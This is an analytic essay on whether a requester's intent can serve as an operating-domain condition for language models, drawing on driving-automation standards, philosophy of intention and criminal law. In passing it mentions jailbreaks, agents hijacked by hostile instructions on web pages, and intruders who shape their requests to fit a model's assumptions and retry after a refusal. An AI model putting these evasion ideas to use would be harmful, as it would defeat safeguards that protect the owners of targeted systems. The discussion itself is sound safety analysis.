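# User intent as a hidden condition in the operating domain of language models

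## Operating domains, from vehicles to language models

An operating domain is the stated set of conditions under which a system's makers designed it to work safely. The idea comes from automated driving, where engineers call it the operational design domain, or ODD. A manufacturer chooses certain roads, weather and speeds, shows that the car can drive itself safely in those conditions, and makes sure it does not keep driving itself outside them. Since 2023, safety researchers have tried to apply the idea to general-purpose AI, including large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

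What a language model can safely do for a requester often depends on the requester's intent, which no sensor can detect, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with cars. The requester is the person or organisation on whose behalf a request reaches the model, and their intent is what they plan to do with the answer. Two requesters with opposite intents can send identical words.

### Domains on the road

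SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving system. These can include weather, geography, time of day, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. In one very narrow example, a vehicle drives only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. In another, a truck carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away by one prescribed route. A narrow ODD makes the maker's task easier because the system has to be shown to work under fewer conditions.

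ASAM, an industry association, develops a common format for describing operating domains. Its *OpenODD Concept Paper* mentions a "motorway chauffeur" that works only on four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions, which we use here as a simple running example. If we add a top speed of 70 km/h, the system's domain has three conditions: road type, weather and speed. Each condition that helps describe an operating domain is called a domain attribute.

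ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) sorts attributes under three headings: fixed scenery such as roads and junctions, environmental conditions such as rain and light, and moving things, including other traffic and the vehicle itself. A manufacturer may add attributes but must supply an objective measurement for every one. ISO's example defines light rain as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. Attributes can also depend on one another, so a vehicle might be limited to 70 km/h on a dry road and 40 km/h in rain. A boundary can also include a time limit, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain.

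The numbers matter because the vehicle has to check them while it drives. Runtime monitoring compares the current conditions around the vehicle with those in its stated domain. When the two stop matching, which is called a domain exit, the vehicle must hand over to a human driver or bring itself to a safe state, which the standards call a minimal risk condition. ISO wants the monitoring to predict an exit early enough to leave time for either response.

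A brief lapse in a required condition does not always count as leaving the operating domain. In one of SAE International's examples, a driving system that requires visible lane lines reaches a short stretch where the paint has worn away, and it continues by relying on a digital map and the car in front. When the lines later disappear for longer, the system prompts the human to take over.

Under University of York guidance on assuring such vehicles, the developer has to show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, that it detects when they no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state. The first and third claims depend on the second, because a rule about rain is useless if there is no way to tell whether it is raining.

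These lists don't include the purpose of the trip. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the edition of the SAE vocabulary issued jointly with ISO, classes decisions about whether, when and where to travel as "strategic" and excludes them from the driving task. A driverless taxi taking a burglar to a house is as much within its domain as one taking a nurse to the house next door. The omission is sensible for vehicles because the passenger's plans don't affect whether the taxi hits a cyclist, but a requester's plans can determine whether a language model's answer does harm.

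### What reaches a language model

Language models take text as input, and many also take images and other files. DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec*, a copy of OpenAI's specification of how its models should behave, describes a valid input as a conversation, which is a list of messages. Each message has a role that shows whether it came from the platform, the application's developer, the user, the assistant or a tool. Earlier turns stay in the list and influence later answers.

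Many models now also act as agents, calling tools such as a web search or a command line during a task. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes a set-up in which each tool's output is added to the same running context and conditions the agent's next step. A coding agent may therefore have a lot of information about the task, such as a repository, its documentation and the results of the last ten commands, but how much this reveals about the person who set the task varies widely.

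Sometimes the company running the model also holds account data. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets security professionals verify their identity or their organisation, then relaxes the restrictions on their accounts in three tiers. A request for help with a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weak points) may therefore be allowed from one account and blocked from another. In OpenAI's demonstration of its comparable scheme, a default account that asks for a working exploit for a published vulnerability gets either a warning that points to the scheme or an offer of purely defensive help.

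Outside such schemes, a model usually has much less information about the user. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution for Claude, a long statement of how its Claude models should behave, that Claude "typically can't verify who it is speaking with". A vehicle can detect rain with a sensor, but a language model usually has to rely on what users choose to type about themselves.

Companies leave some decisions to safeguard classifiers, which are separate from the main model and label requests or answers so that the system can allow, block or redirect them. Anthropic attached several to Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, to detect and block dangerous uses in cybersecurity. It also used access controls, safety training of the model and monitoring after the fact.

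Cybersecurity is hard for such classifiers because so many requests are dual use, meaning that the answer serves both legitimate and harmful ends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from someone about to patch the code or someone about to attack it. The problem also arises outside computing. Anthropic gives the example of a question about the tactics of people who prey on children, which could come from a worried parent or a predator.

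On the riskier kinds of security work, Anthropic says, "What separates the legitimate case from the harmful one is context", meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Neither is a property of the request's wording. Lacking that information, the company blocked this whole class of work for Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it knows to be acting properly.

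Suppose a server's administrator and an intruder each ask a language model, in the same words, how to find out whether that server has a weakness an outsider could exploit. The administrator means to fix whatever turns up, and the intruder means to break in. Both use new accounts, attach nothing and give no reason. An answer good enough for the administrator is also good enough for the intruder, because it concerns the same server. Refusing both leaves the administrator without help on work that nobody objects to.

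### An operating domain for general-purpose AI

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed defining an operating domain for general-purpose models. She objected that most audits of AI systems examined a model's general properties without regard to where people would use it. She argued that this makes risk assessment intractable for a model that people can use for almost anything.

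In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and its risk combines how likely the hazard is with how severe the result would be. An assessor cannot estimate either without knowing where the system will be used. One of Khlaaf's worked examples is a language model whose completions are biased against some groups. She rates this hazard as critical in severity and "occasional" in likelihood, between one in a thousand and one in ten. Those ratings would have to change if the model were moved from a hiring tool to a recipe generator. Without a stated domain, the assessor would have to consider every application and could never finish.

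Khlaaf drew a comparison with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. A model released without a stated domain is like a "Level 5" self-driving vehicle, the class for which ISO treats the domain as unlimited. Khlaaf wanted a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and thought it unproductive to insist on first evaluating a general model for every conceivable task.

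Safety engineers McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, also contrast traditional engineering, which assesses a system in its context of use, with work on frontier AI, which mostly assesses a model's capabilities apart from any context. They give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, the main safeguard is a limit on the force it applies to frail people who move unpredictably, while in a factory it may be a reliable way to switch the robot off before maintenance. They report that even an electric motor is hard to assess in isolation, because carmakers may fit one to each wheel or one to an axle, and someone has to work through all the variants. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, depends on context by definition.

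An obvious reply is that customers are paying for generality, and McDermid and colleagues find the focus on bare capabilities unsurprising for that reason. Khlaaf's scheme fits best where somebody has already narrowed the system's job. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* distinguishes domain-specific agents, which have a fixed scope of tasks and only the tools those tasks need, from general-purpose ones such as Claude Code, which can edit files, run commands and reach the internet. The operator of a domain-specific agent could specify its operating domain quickly. The maker of a general-purpose agent would first have to decide what the product is not for, which Khlaaf would presumably welcome.

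Her taxonomy has five categories, each with a list of entries. The right-hand column below fills them in for the server question.

| Category | What it covers | Entry when the administrator or the intruder asks |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | Seventeen fields of use, from human health to law | Security and defence |
| Users and agents | People involved with the system, by role | End user |
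| Vector | The parts and interfaces through which harm can arise or spread | The chat window or programming interface |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, race, religion and others | No bearing on the server |
| Assets | What the deploying organisation must protect, such as data, computing power and money | The same assets |

Every row is the same for both people. A difference would most likely appear in the category for users, but that category lists roles: end user, model user, model subject, data subject, data owner, model owner, data labeller, and the "human in the loop", which Khlaaf divides into nine functions. She does complain that people in AI systems often have "an unclear purpose or goal", but she is referring to the job a human reviewer is supposed to do, for instance whether that person is there to correct errors or to take the blame for them. She uses "intent" to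 mean what the makers want the system to do.

Khlaaf's framework still covers the intruder's break-in, because she defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and those include the server. An assessor could list "the model helps someone attack a server" as a hazard and estimate its severity and likelihood. But the likelihood would be a single figure for all end users, administrators and intruders combined. A company could use that figure to decide whether to offer the service at all, but not to decide which of two identical messages to answer.

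Later attempts to give language models a domain have mostly defined it differently. *OffTopicEval* (2025) defines the domain by topic. A model set up for one use should accept questions that belong to that use and refuse the rest. Every model in the benchmark did badly, though reminders in the prompt improved results considerably. Even a model with a perfect score would classify the administrator's and the intruder's questions the same way, since they ask about the same thing.

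*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) comes closer. Its operating domain for agents goes beyond conditions like weather and road type to cover legitimacy as well as physical feasibility. For example, a hospital robot might be able to get down a crowded corridor but still be barred from it at certain hours. This works because the hospital defines legitimacy by place and time of day, which a robot can check.

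*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) observes that operating domains written by hand by experts become harder to construct as real-world systems grow more complex, and tries to derive the conditions from data alone. For the server question, though, the data would have to include what each person did after reading the answer, and a chat log normally stops at the answer.

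Khlaaf calls her five categories a baseline and encourages deployers to add more. ISO also lets manufacturers extend its taxonomy, provided that they supply a measurement. A developer could therefore add "the requester intends to protect the server" to the operating domain. This condition would separate the request worth answering from the one worth refusing. But the administrator and the intruder have sent the same words, so it is unclear whether the difference in their intent can mark the boundary of a domain.

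## What a requester's intent is

"The requester intends to protect the server" needs a definition as firm as ISO's for light rain before anyone asks how to measure it.

*Intention* (Anscombe, 1957) distinguishes between intending to do something later, doing something intentionally, and the intention with which someone does it. The administrator and the intruder both type their question intentionally, but with different intentions, and this third sense is the one that matters for a request. A requester intends a harm if, when they send the request, they plan to use the answer to cause it, either as a goal or as a step towards one. An intruder who breaks in only to get money still intends the break-in.

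The word "plan" follows *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984), which argues that intentions are parts of plans and cannot be reduced to desires and beliefs. Someone who knows there is time for only one can sensibly want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, but cannot sensibly intend to do both. So an employee who would like to read the boss's email but hasn't decided to do so has a desire and no intent.

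Anscombe also gives a test of intent. A person who does one thing to bring about another cannot still have that aim in doing it once they accept that the first won't lead to the second. If the intruder became convinced that asking would never lead to a break-in, they would lose their reason for asking. The administrator would welcome the same news, because they aren't asking in order to cause a break-in.

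### One act, several descriptions

Anscombe's best-known example, reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, is a man pumping drinking water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the source and told him so. The people in the house are party chiefs who are exterminating the Jews, and the poisoner hopes better people will replace them. As the man's arm goes up and down, he is contracting certain muscles, casting an odd shadow on a rockery and clicking out a rhythm with the pump.

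For Anscombe, this is one action with many true descriptions. It is intentional under those descriptions for which "Why are you doing that?" is a request for his reasons. The question doesn't apply if his answer is "I didn't know I was," so if he hasn't noticed the rhythm, he isn't tapping it intentionally. The intentional descriptions form a series in which each later one gives his intention in doing what comes before: he moves his arm to pump, pumps to fill the cistern, and fills the cistern to poison the household.

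Imagine another man at the same pump who has heard nothing about the poison. His arm movements, the water and the deaths are the same, but his series stops at filling the cistern, and nobody could tell the two men apart by watching them pump. Similarly, both people who send the server question type a message in order to ask a model, and ask in order to learn how an outsider could get in. They differ only in the next step, which hasn't happened yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) mentions someone who buys flour and eggs with the intention of baking and turns on the oven a week later. Like buying the ingredients, a request to a language model is often an early step toward something the person intends to do later.

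Anscombe thought that the study of intention should start with what a person physically does, and that we can often tell what people are up to by looking. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, objects that if this is a claim about what intentions are, it confuses how we learn about a thing with the thing itself, as if electrons depended on the blips they cause on an instrument. Whoever is right, a model has the same difficulty, because it gets only one question, while someone who followed an intruder for a week would see the break-in.

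### Six things that are easily mistaken for intent

Motive is the broadest of these concepts. Anscombe counts revenge as a motive, though it responds to a past act, and also friendship, which explains an act without naming any result. An administrator who works for wages and an intruder who sells stolen data may both be motivated by money but have opposite intents. Three intruders motivated by greed, revenge and boredom all intend to break in. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, summarises the appeal of a man who had pleaded guilty after getting into Facebook's computers. The court treated his motive as relevant to the sentence.

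A stated purpose is text, and the intruder can type "I run this server" as easily as the administrator can. Research on language models often uses "intent" to mean what the wording suggests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) assigns intent "using only the prompt" and acknowledges that the label can be subjective. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) has a classifier summarise the user's goal from the prompt, and *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) writes benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task. These labels describe apparent intent, which is worth studying but is the same for the administrator and the intruder.

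People also foresee harms that they don't aim at. Suppose the administrator plans to test the weakness on the live server, knowing that this will cut customers off for ten minutes. The outage isn't part of the plan, and nobody would be disappointed if it didn't happen. Bentham called such results "obliquely" intentional. Philosophers disagree about how to classify them. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a man who keeps pumping water for his wages after learning that it is poisoned poisons the household intentionally, although he doesn't intend their deaths. Anscombe holds that "I was only doing my job" is not the kind of answer that makes the poisoning intentional. On either view the deaths are not part of his plan, so by the definition used here he knows of the harm but doesn't intend it.

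Judging whether content is harmful means considering everyone who might ask for it, so a particular requester may have a legitimate reason for wanting harmful content. Anthropic describes the cybersecurity uses it prohibits outright as offering far more to attackers than to defenders, but acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of them, such as techniques for evading detection. Harmless content can also serve a harmful intent. An intruder might ask for a polite email to a server company's help desk as part of a plan to talk someone into revealing a password.

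Authorisation is permission to do the act, and either authorisation or good intent can exist without the other. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had used his own valid login to look up a number plate for money, and prosecutors charged him with exceeding his authorised access to a computer. The Supreme Court of the United States held that he had not, because the statute covers people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, and he had only misused a part that was open to him. An administrator who looks up the server's weakness to sell it would be in the same position.

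A stranger who probes the server uninvited, meaning to warn its owner, has a good purpose but no permission. The CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp view on the DoJ's new guidance for prosecutors* quotes the US Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research. That definition depends largely on purpose, since the researcher must be accessing the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw. In England and Wales, the basic offence of unauthorised access requires only that the person intended to gain access and knew they had no authority, so the well-meaning stranger could be guilty of it. Intent to commit a further crime, such as theft or blackmail, makes it a more serious offence and raises the maximum sentence from two years to five.

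A requester's intent is separate from their capability, which is what they are able to do with the answer. An intruder who couldn't follow the instructions has still planned a break-in, and Bratman allows that a video-game player may intend to hit a target while doubting that they will. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, measures capability gain separately, as how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. An intruder who asks a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw has the same intent now as in December 2021, but a jailbreak that got the model to find it would have been rated serious then, if nothing else could find it, and would score zero now that every scanner detects it.

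### How criminal law grades states of mind

The *Model Penal Code*, a template the American Law Institute drew up for US states, sets out four grades of culpability. The table illustrates them with a case in which someone publishes what a model told them about another person's server, and a stranger uses that information to break in.

| Grade | Test | State of mind of the person who publishes |
|---|---|---|
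| Purpose | Causing the result is their conscious object | Publishes so that someone will break in |
| Knowledge | They are aware that the result is practically certain | Wants to show off, and is practically sure that someone will break in |
| Recklessness | They consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Sees a real chance of a break-in and publishes anyway |
| Negligence | They should be aware of such a risk | Never thinks of it, though a reasonable person would |

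Under the Code, "with intent" means only the first grade. A boundary based on recklessness or negligence would still depend partly on the requester's purpose, even though their awareness of an obvious risk is easier to guess than their plans. Both grades require a gross deviation from acceptable conduct, and a court judges that partly by the purpose of what the person was doing. For example, publishing a flaw to get it fixed may justify a risk that publishing it for fun does not.

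The Code also counts a conditional purpose as a purpose, unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent. An intruder who will break in only if it looks easy therefore has the purpose, while a tester who will break in only if the owner agrees does not, because the owner's consent removes the harm.

Courts cannot directly observe any of these states either. Under the *Criminal Justice Act 1967*, a court in England and Wales need not infer that someone intended a result merely because it was a natural and probable consequence of their actions. It must consider all the evidence and draw the inferences that seem proper. For programs that could be used for hacking, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to ask, among other things, whether the supplier posted the program openly or sent it to a vetted list of security professionals. Courts weigh such evidence after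 someone has acted, whereas a language model has to decide how to respond before the requester does anything with the answer.

### Hard cases

Someone who reads about a data breach might ask, out of curiosity, how an outsider could find a weakness in that company's server. Anscombe accepts "for no particular reason" as a proper answer to "Why?", so a person can ask intentionally with no further intention. It is still a fact about this requester's intent that they don't plan to break into the server, and they don't plan to protect it either. A domain limited to people who intend protection would therefore exclude them, but a domain that excludes only people who intend an attack would include them. The negative wording seems clearly better, because idle curiosity is such an ordinary reason to ask a question.

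Whether a requester intends harm when they ask is a different question from whether harm will follow. Suppose the same reader had no harmful intent when they asked, but the answer encouraged them to break in. A perfect mind-reader would still have let the request through. People can also intend harm without causing it. Anscombe points out that a person can form a complete intention and then do nothing about it, because something prevents them or they change their mind. Other people are still toying with the idea as they type, and for some of them there may be no definite fact about whether they intend it, since a temptation doesn't become a plan at any exact moment.

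An honest administrator might forward the answer to a colleague, who uses it to break in. If the administrator asked on their own account, the requester's intent was harmless and the colleague's intent came in later. If the colleague put them up to asking, the administrator made the request on the colleague's behalf, and the colleague's intent is what counts. The Crown Prosecution Service describes a similar 1998 case, in which two police officers got a computer operator to look up records for their personal use without his knowing the purpose. The operator acted in good faith, but that did not show what the officers intended. The House of Lords later remarked that he had not exceeded his authority.

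A company hires a tester to examine one server, and the tester goes on to another. If they planned this from the start, they already had the harmful intent when they asked the model for help. If they decided halfway through, they did not have it yet, and if they misread the contract, they never had it. Under English law, the tester who misread the contract would not be guilty of unauthorised access, because the offence requires actual knowledge that the access was unauthorised, and even recklessness is not enough. In all three cases, though, the contract did not cover the other server, and anyone with a copy could have checked that before the tester typed anything.

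Software agents make it harder to say whose plan a request belongs to. Suppose an administrator tells an agent to keep the server secure, and overnight the agent asks another model how an outsider could get in. The requester is the administrator, who has an overall aim but never thought of this question and has no plan for the answer. In Anscombe's series of descriptions, the administrator supplied only the last one, the overall aim, and the agent filled in the rest. If the agent has picked up hostile instructions from a web page, the administrator's intent is still innocent but no longer affects where the answer goes. Defining the requester as a person or organisation also sets aside whether an agent can have intentions, which would matter if one pursued an aim that nobody had given it.

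### Which sense a boundary would need

A domain boundary would need the narrowest of these senses, in which, when the request is sent, the person or organisation behind it has no plan to use the answer to cause harm, either as an end or as a means. This includes the curious reader and also the show-off who publishes other people's weaknesses. To exclude the show-off, a company would need another condition about what the requester believes will happen. The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes a similar distinction, with one offence for supplying a tool intending its criminal use and another for supplying it believing such use is likely. Anthropic notes that attackers sometimes build exploits from public vulnerability reports, yet security professionals have long thought that responsible disclosure does more good than harm. A rule against knowingly risking misuse could exclude many of the people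 who write those reports from a language model's domain.

Authorisation is a better condition than intent when the wrong consists of acting without the owner's permission. Permission exists outside the requester's head and before the request. It can name particular machines and dates, and the owner can confirm it, although checking it has its own difficulties. The *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, in the text that the Council of the European Union issued in 2025, makes roughly this distinction. It defines illegal access as entering a system "without right", though states may also require dishonest intent. For the offence of obtaining hacking tools, it requires an intent to use them for crime and exempts tools meant for authorised testing. A coding agent that is about to connect to a server is close to the case of access, so permission is the natural condition. A chatbot that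 explains how to find a weakness is closer to a supplier of tools, for which the treaty requires intent.

Permission also requires someone who can give it. The server has an owner who can give permission, but nobody can authorise a question about how predators approach children, so a worried parent who asks it has no permission to show.

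## What makes a condition usable as a domain attribute

If harmful intent means a plan to use the answer to cause harm, a developer can write "the requester has no such plan" into an operating domain as easily as a carmaker writes "dry road", but writing it down doesn't by itself make the condition usable. The way driving engineers use their attributes implies five requirements for a usable condition, only some of which the standards state.

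### What driving demands of an attribute

An attribute needs a definition that gives it a value. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) assigns each attribute a data type, the set of values it can take, and treats a reading as a function from a time and a place to one of those values. In Shakeri's example, road type can be motorway, regional or rural; speed is a real number; and the presence of a pedestrian is true or false. The example domain requires a motorway, no pedestrians and a speed below 60 km/h.

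The value must also affect safety. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) lists a minimum tyre pressure among typical conditions. The car's paint colour would not belong in an operating domain, even though a camera could read it almost without error, because it has no bearing on safety. ISO lets manufacturers leave out any attribute that doesn't matter to how their system operates.

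The system then has to sense the condition while it runs, with a known error rate. ASAM and ISO both require measurable attributes. The monitor in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* shows why the error rate matters. It forecasts the domain's variables several steps ahead and estimates how likely the vehicle is to leave its limits, issuing a standard warning at one probability and a critical warning at a higher one. If the vehicle leaves its limits half the time when the monitor forecasts a 20% chance, the warnings will come too late, however carefully someone chose the thresholds.

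A reading of a condition has to stay true for as long as the system relies on it. Rain can start at any moment, but a car measures it repeatedly, so each reading only has to stay true long enough for the car to slow down or hand over control. A system that takes a single irreversible action needs a condition that lasts much longer.

The person or thing being measured should also have no control over the reading. Engineers working on automated driving can usually assume this, because conditions such as rain can't act to change a measurement in their favor. The requirement becomes important when the system measures a person who wants a particular result.

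### Describing a domain and monitoring it

An attribute normally appears both in the domain that a manufacturer writes at design time and in what ISO calls the "current operational domain", the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. A condition that is defined and affects safety can be used to describe a domain, but it is useless for monitoring unless the system can also take a reading of it that stays valid and that nobody can manipulate.

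The behaviour of other road users is useful mainly as a design-time condition. ISO places it in the scenarios used for testing, not in the domain itself. In a test, an engineer decides that a dummy pedestrian will step off the kerb when the car is 20 metres away, so the engineer knows the dummy's "intention" exactly. A model developer can do the same with the server question by telling one tester to play the administrator and another to play the intruder, then checking the response each receives. Once the product is on sale, nobody tells the developer which of the two is asking.

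A driver's attentiveness is nearly the reverse. ISO leaves the driver's role out of the operating domain and covers conditions inside the vehicle in an annex. Yet when a vehicle relies on a human to take over, there is good reason to monitor whether that person is watching. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, recall the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The driving system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle, lost track of the person's path, and failed to warn the distracted safety driver. A domain made up of roads and weather does not include that distraction. A cabin camera can track where a driver is looking, but people can look at the road while thinking about something else.

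The table applies the five requirements to six conditions.

| Condition | Definition | Bearing on safety | Sensing at runtime | How long a reading lasts | Control by the person measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | A short list of types | Strong | Maps, position and cameras | Until the vehicle turns off | None |
| Rainfall | Millimetres an hour | Usually strong | Rain sensors and cameras | Minutes | None |
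| Driver's attentiveness | Clear for gaze, vague for attention | Strong if the driver must take over | Indirect, through a camera | Seconds | Some |
| Pedestrian's intention to cross | What the person is about to do | Strong | Prediction from movement, with measurable errors | Seconds | Some, but little reason to deceive |
| User's age | Date of birth | Moderate, as a stand-in for maturity | An estimate from behaviour, or a document | Years | High for a typed date, low for a document |
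| Requester's intent | A plan to cause harm with the answer | Strong for dual-use requests | No direct reading, and rarely a later check | Unknown | High, since requesters write their own requests |

A requester's intent can be defined well and matters to safety, which makes it tempting to include in a domain boundary, but it is hard to detect. A reading of intent would also have to stay valid for a long time. The definition covers intent only at the moment the request is sent, but an answer about a server's weakness stays useful for weeks, and a person who meant well on Monday can change their mind by Friday. The car can measure a condition again before every decision, but a language model cannot take back an explanation that someone has already read.

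### Whose idea of the domain?

Even rainfall is a good attribute only if rain makes driving hard for the particular car. Ryan and McDermid doubt that engineers can assume this. Engineers describe operating domains in terms natural to people, while a neural network receives arrays of numbers. Fog and rain are hard for human drivers but may not be equally hard for the network, which can also fail on a scene that no human would find difficult. In their example, an object detector labels a piece of street art as a bus.

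They propose using the human description for the initial design, then probing the trained network for the conditions in which it actually works and building the monitoring around those. They admit that they don't know how feasible this is. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies such monitoring to aircraft landing by camera, supports the diagnosis. It finds that the boundaries engineers set for a whole system don't always match the boundaries in the data that matter to its learned parts. It also observes that engineers often use machine learning because nobody can fully specify the domain, which makes it slightly awkward to require a full specification.

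Intent is a distinctly human category, and the mismatch is greater than with rain. Heavy rain can make a car drive worse, but harmful intent doesn't make a language model answer worse. A better model is more useful to the intruder. A monitor that looks for inputs unlike the training data would flag the intruder's question only if it also flagged the administrator's.

Intent matters to safety only if "safe operation" includes what people do with the output. Khlaaf's definition of safety includes it, although none of her five categories has an entry for it. Shakeri's formulation, in which the operating domain protects a system from conditions that exceed its capabilities, is much harder to apply to intent, because the risk in the intruder's question comes from the model being well able to answer it.

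### Hidden intentions on the road

Safety engineers have dealt with hidden intentions before. A person standing at the kerb may be about to cross or waiting for a bus, and no sensor can detect the difference directly. The example domain in Shakeri avoids this problem by referring to whether pedestrians are present, which a car can check, rather than what they intend to do. Restricting a car to motorways largely avoids it too, since ISO defines motorways as roads where pedestrians are prohibited.

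On ordinary streets, a car has to predict whether pedestrians will cross. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) uses the usual test, in which a program watches about half a second of video and predicts whether a pedestrian will cross one to two seconds later. *MTF-Net* (2026) reports 93% accuracy on each of the two most popular datasets, PIE and JAAD. But accuracy depends heavily on which pedestrians the test includes. The system in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) is right 91% of the time on all of JAAD, but 74% of the time on the part that leaves out the many people who are doing nothing related to crossing.

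Crossing is harder to predict further ahead. In *GLANCE-LT* (2026), an existing model's accuracy on PIE falls from 87% one second ahead to 78% four seconds ahead. Only 27% of the four-second samples show someone who goes on to cross, so always answering "won't cross" would be right 73% of the time. Another model did worse than chance on JAAD after its testers trained it on PIE. An error rate measured on one set of streets may therefore be a poor estimate of the error rate on another.

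None of this would satisfy an engineer who wanted to use "nobody intends to step out" as a domain limit. But researchers can at least measure how bad the predictions are, because the hidden intention turns into movement within a few seconds and the rest of the video shows who crossed.

A car can also avoid relying on the prediction by slowing down near a crowded kerb. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 10 metres from 30 km/h. Slowing down protects the person who steps out and delays everyone else by a few seconds.

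Engineers rely on assumptions about reasonable conduct in cases that neither prediction nor caution covers. For example, they assume that a person behind a safety barrier won't vault it at the last moment as a car passes. Without such assumptions, the car could never pass anyone at a useful speed. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes an operating domain, together with strategies for responding to objects and events, as an attempt to turn an open world into a closed one under stated assumptions. The paper argues for monitoring because a smaller domain reduces the risk that the assumptions are wrong but never removes it.

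Of these methods, prediction is the hardest for a language model to borrow. A pedestrian who is going to cross has to approach the road, and that movement is early evidence of intent. The administrator and the intruder have sent the same text, so the text can't be used to tell their intentions apart. And because a chat log normally ends at the answer, there is no outcome to check a prediction against, and the error rate stays unknown.

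When a user's intent is unclear, a language model can give a more general answer, much as a car can slow down near a pedestrian, but the comparison holds only in part. An administrator who needs to find a particular weakness may get nothing useful from general advice, whereas a pedestrian waiting for a bus hardly notices a slower car.

The counterpart to assuming reasonable conduct on the road is assuming that people who ask a model questions mean no harm. Most don't, and this seems the right policy for questions whose answers can do little damage. But the assumption is unusually safe on the road because pedestrians also want to avoid a collision, and those who break it are the most likely to get hurt. An intruder gains by breaking it and bears none of the damage. Intruders can also learn which assumptions shape a model's answers, write their requests to fit, and try again in a new conversation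 if the first attempt fails.

### A boundary based on age

Companies already set operating boundaries based on facts about users that they cannot measure directly. OpenAI estimates whether each account on ChatGPT's consumer plans belongs to someone under 18. According to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the estimate draws on how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. When OpenAI is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it defaults to what it calls "a safer experience."

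Since August 2026 that default has been called ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically gives this version to anyone its system estimates to be under 18, or who gives an age between 13 and 17. It has stronger protections on subjects such as violence, self-harm and sexual content. Under the rules in *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an estimate can override the date of birth that a user typed at sign-up. Estimates can also change, so an account may lose the adult version. The account stays active, and an adult can get the restrictions lifted by proving their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country. OpenAI stops running predictions on an account once its user has verified their age.

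Age estimates are sometimes wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system had at times taken about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 a week, so at that rate it would treat about 12 million of them as adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were wrongly placed in the teenage version and were reluctant to hand over personal documents to get out.

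A rain sensor with a 12% error rate would be a poor basis for letting a car drive, but the age boundary is still usable with errors like these because an adult misclassified as a minor still has a working chatbot and can appeal. More importantly, age has a correct answer. A person's date of birth is fixed before they open an account, the state has a record of it, and nobody can change it by choosing their words well. The company can compare its estimates with the results of identity checks to learn something about its error rate, although the people who ask for a check are hardly a random sample.

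### A boundary based on nationality

The US government set a much stricter boundary on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

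The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had also retrained a safeguard classifier. General access to Fable 5 returned the next day, on 1 July.

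Nationality is an exceptionally well-defined attribute. The law defines who is a foreign national, people rarely change their citizenship, and passports record it. It failed as a condition only because the company could not reliably detect it. An internet address can suggest which country a user is in, but it would not have identified a French engineer in Seattle as a foreign national. Because the government's order barred every foreign national, no error rate was acceptable, and the company could be certain of staying inside the boundary only by serving nobody. OpenAI can rely on guesses for its age boundary because it is allowed to make some errors.

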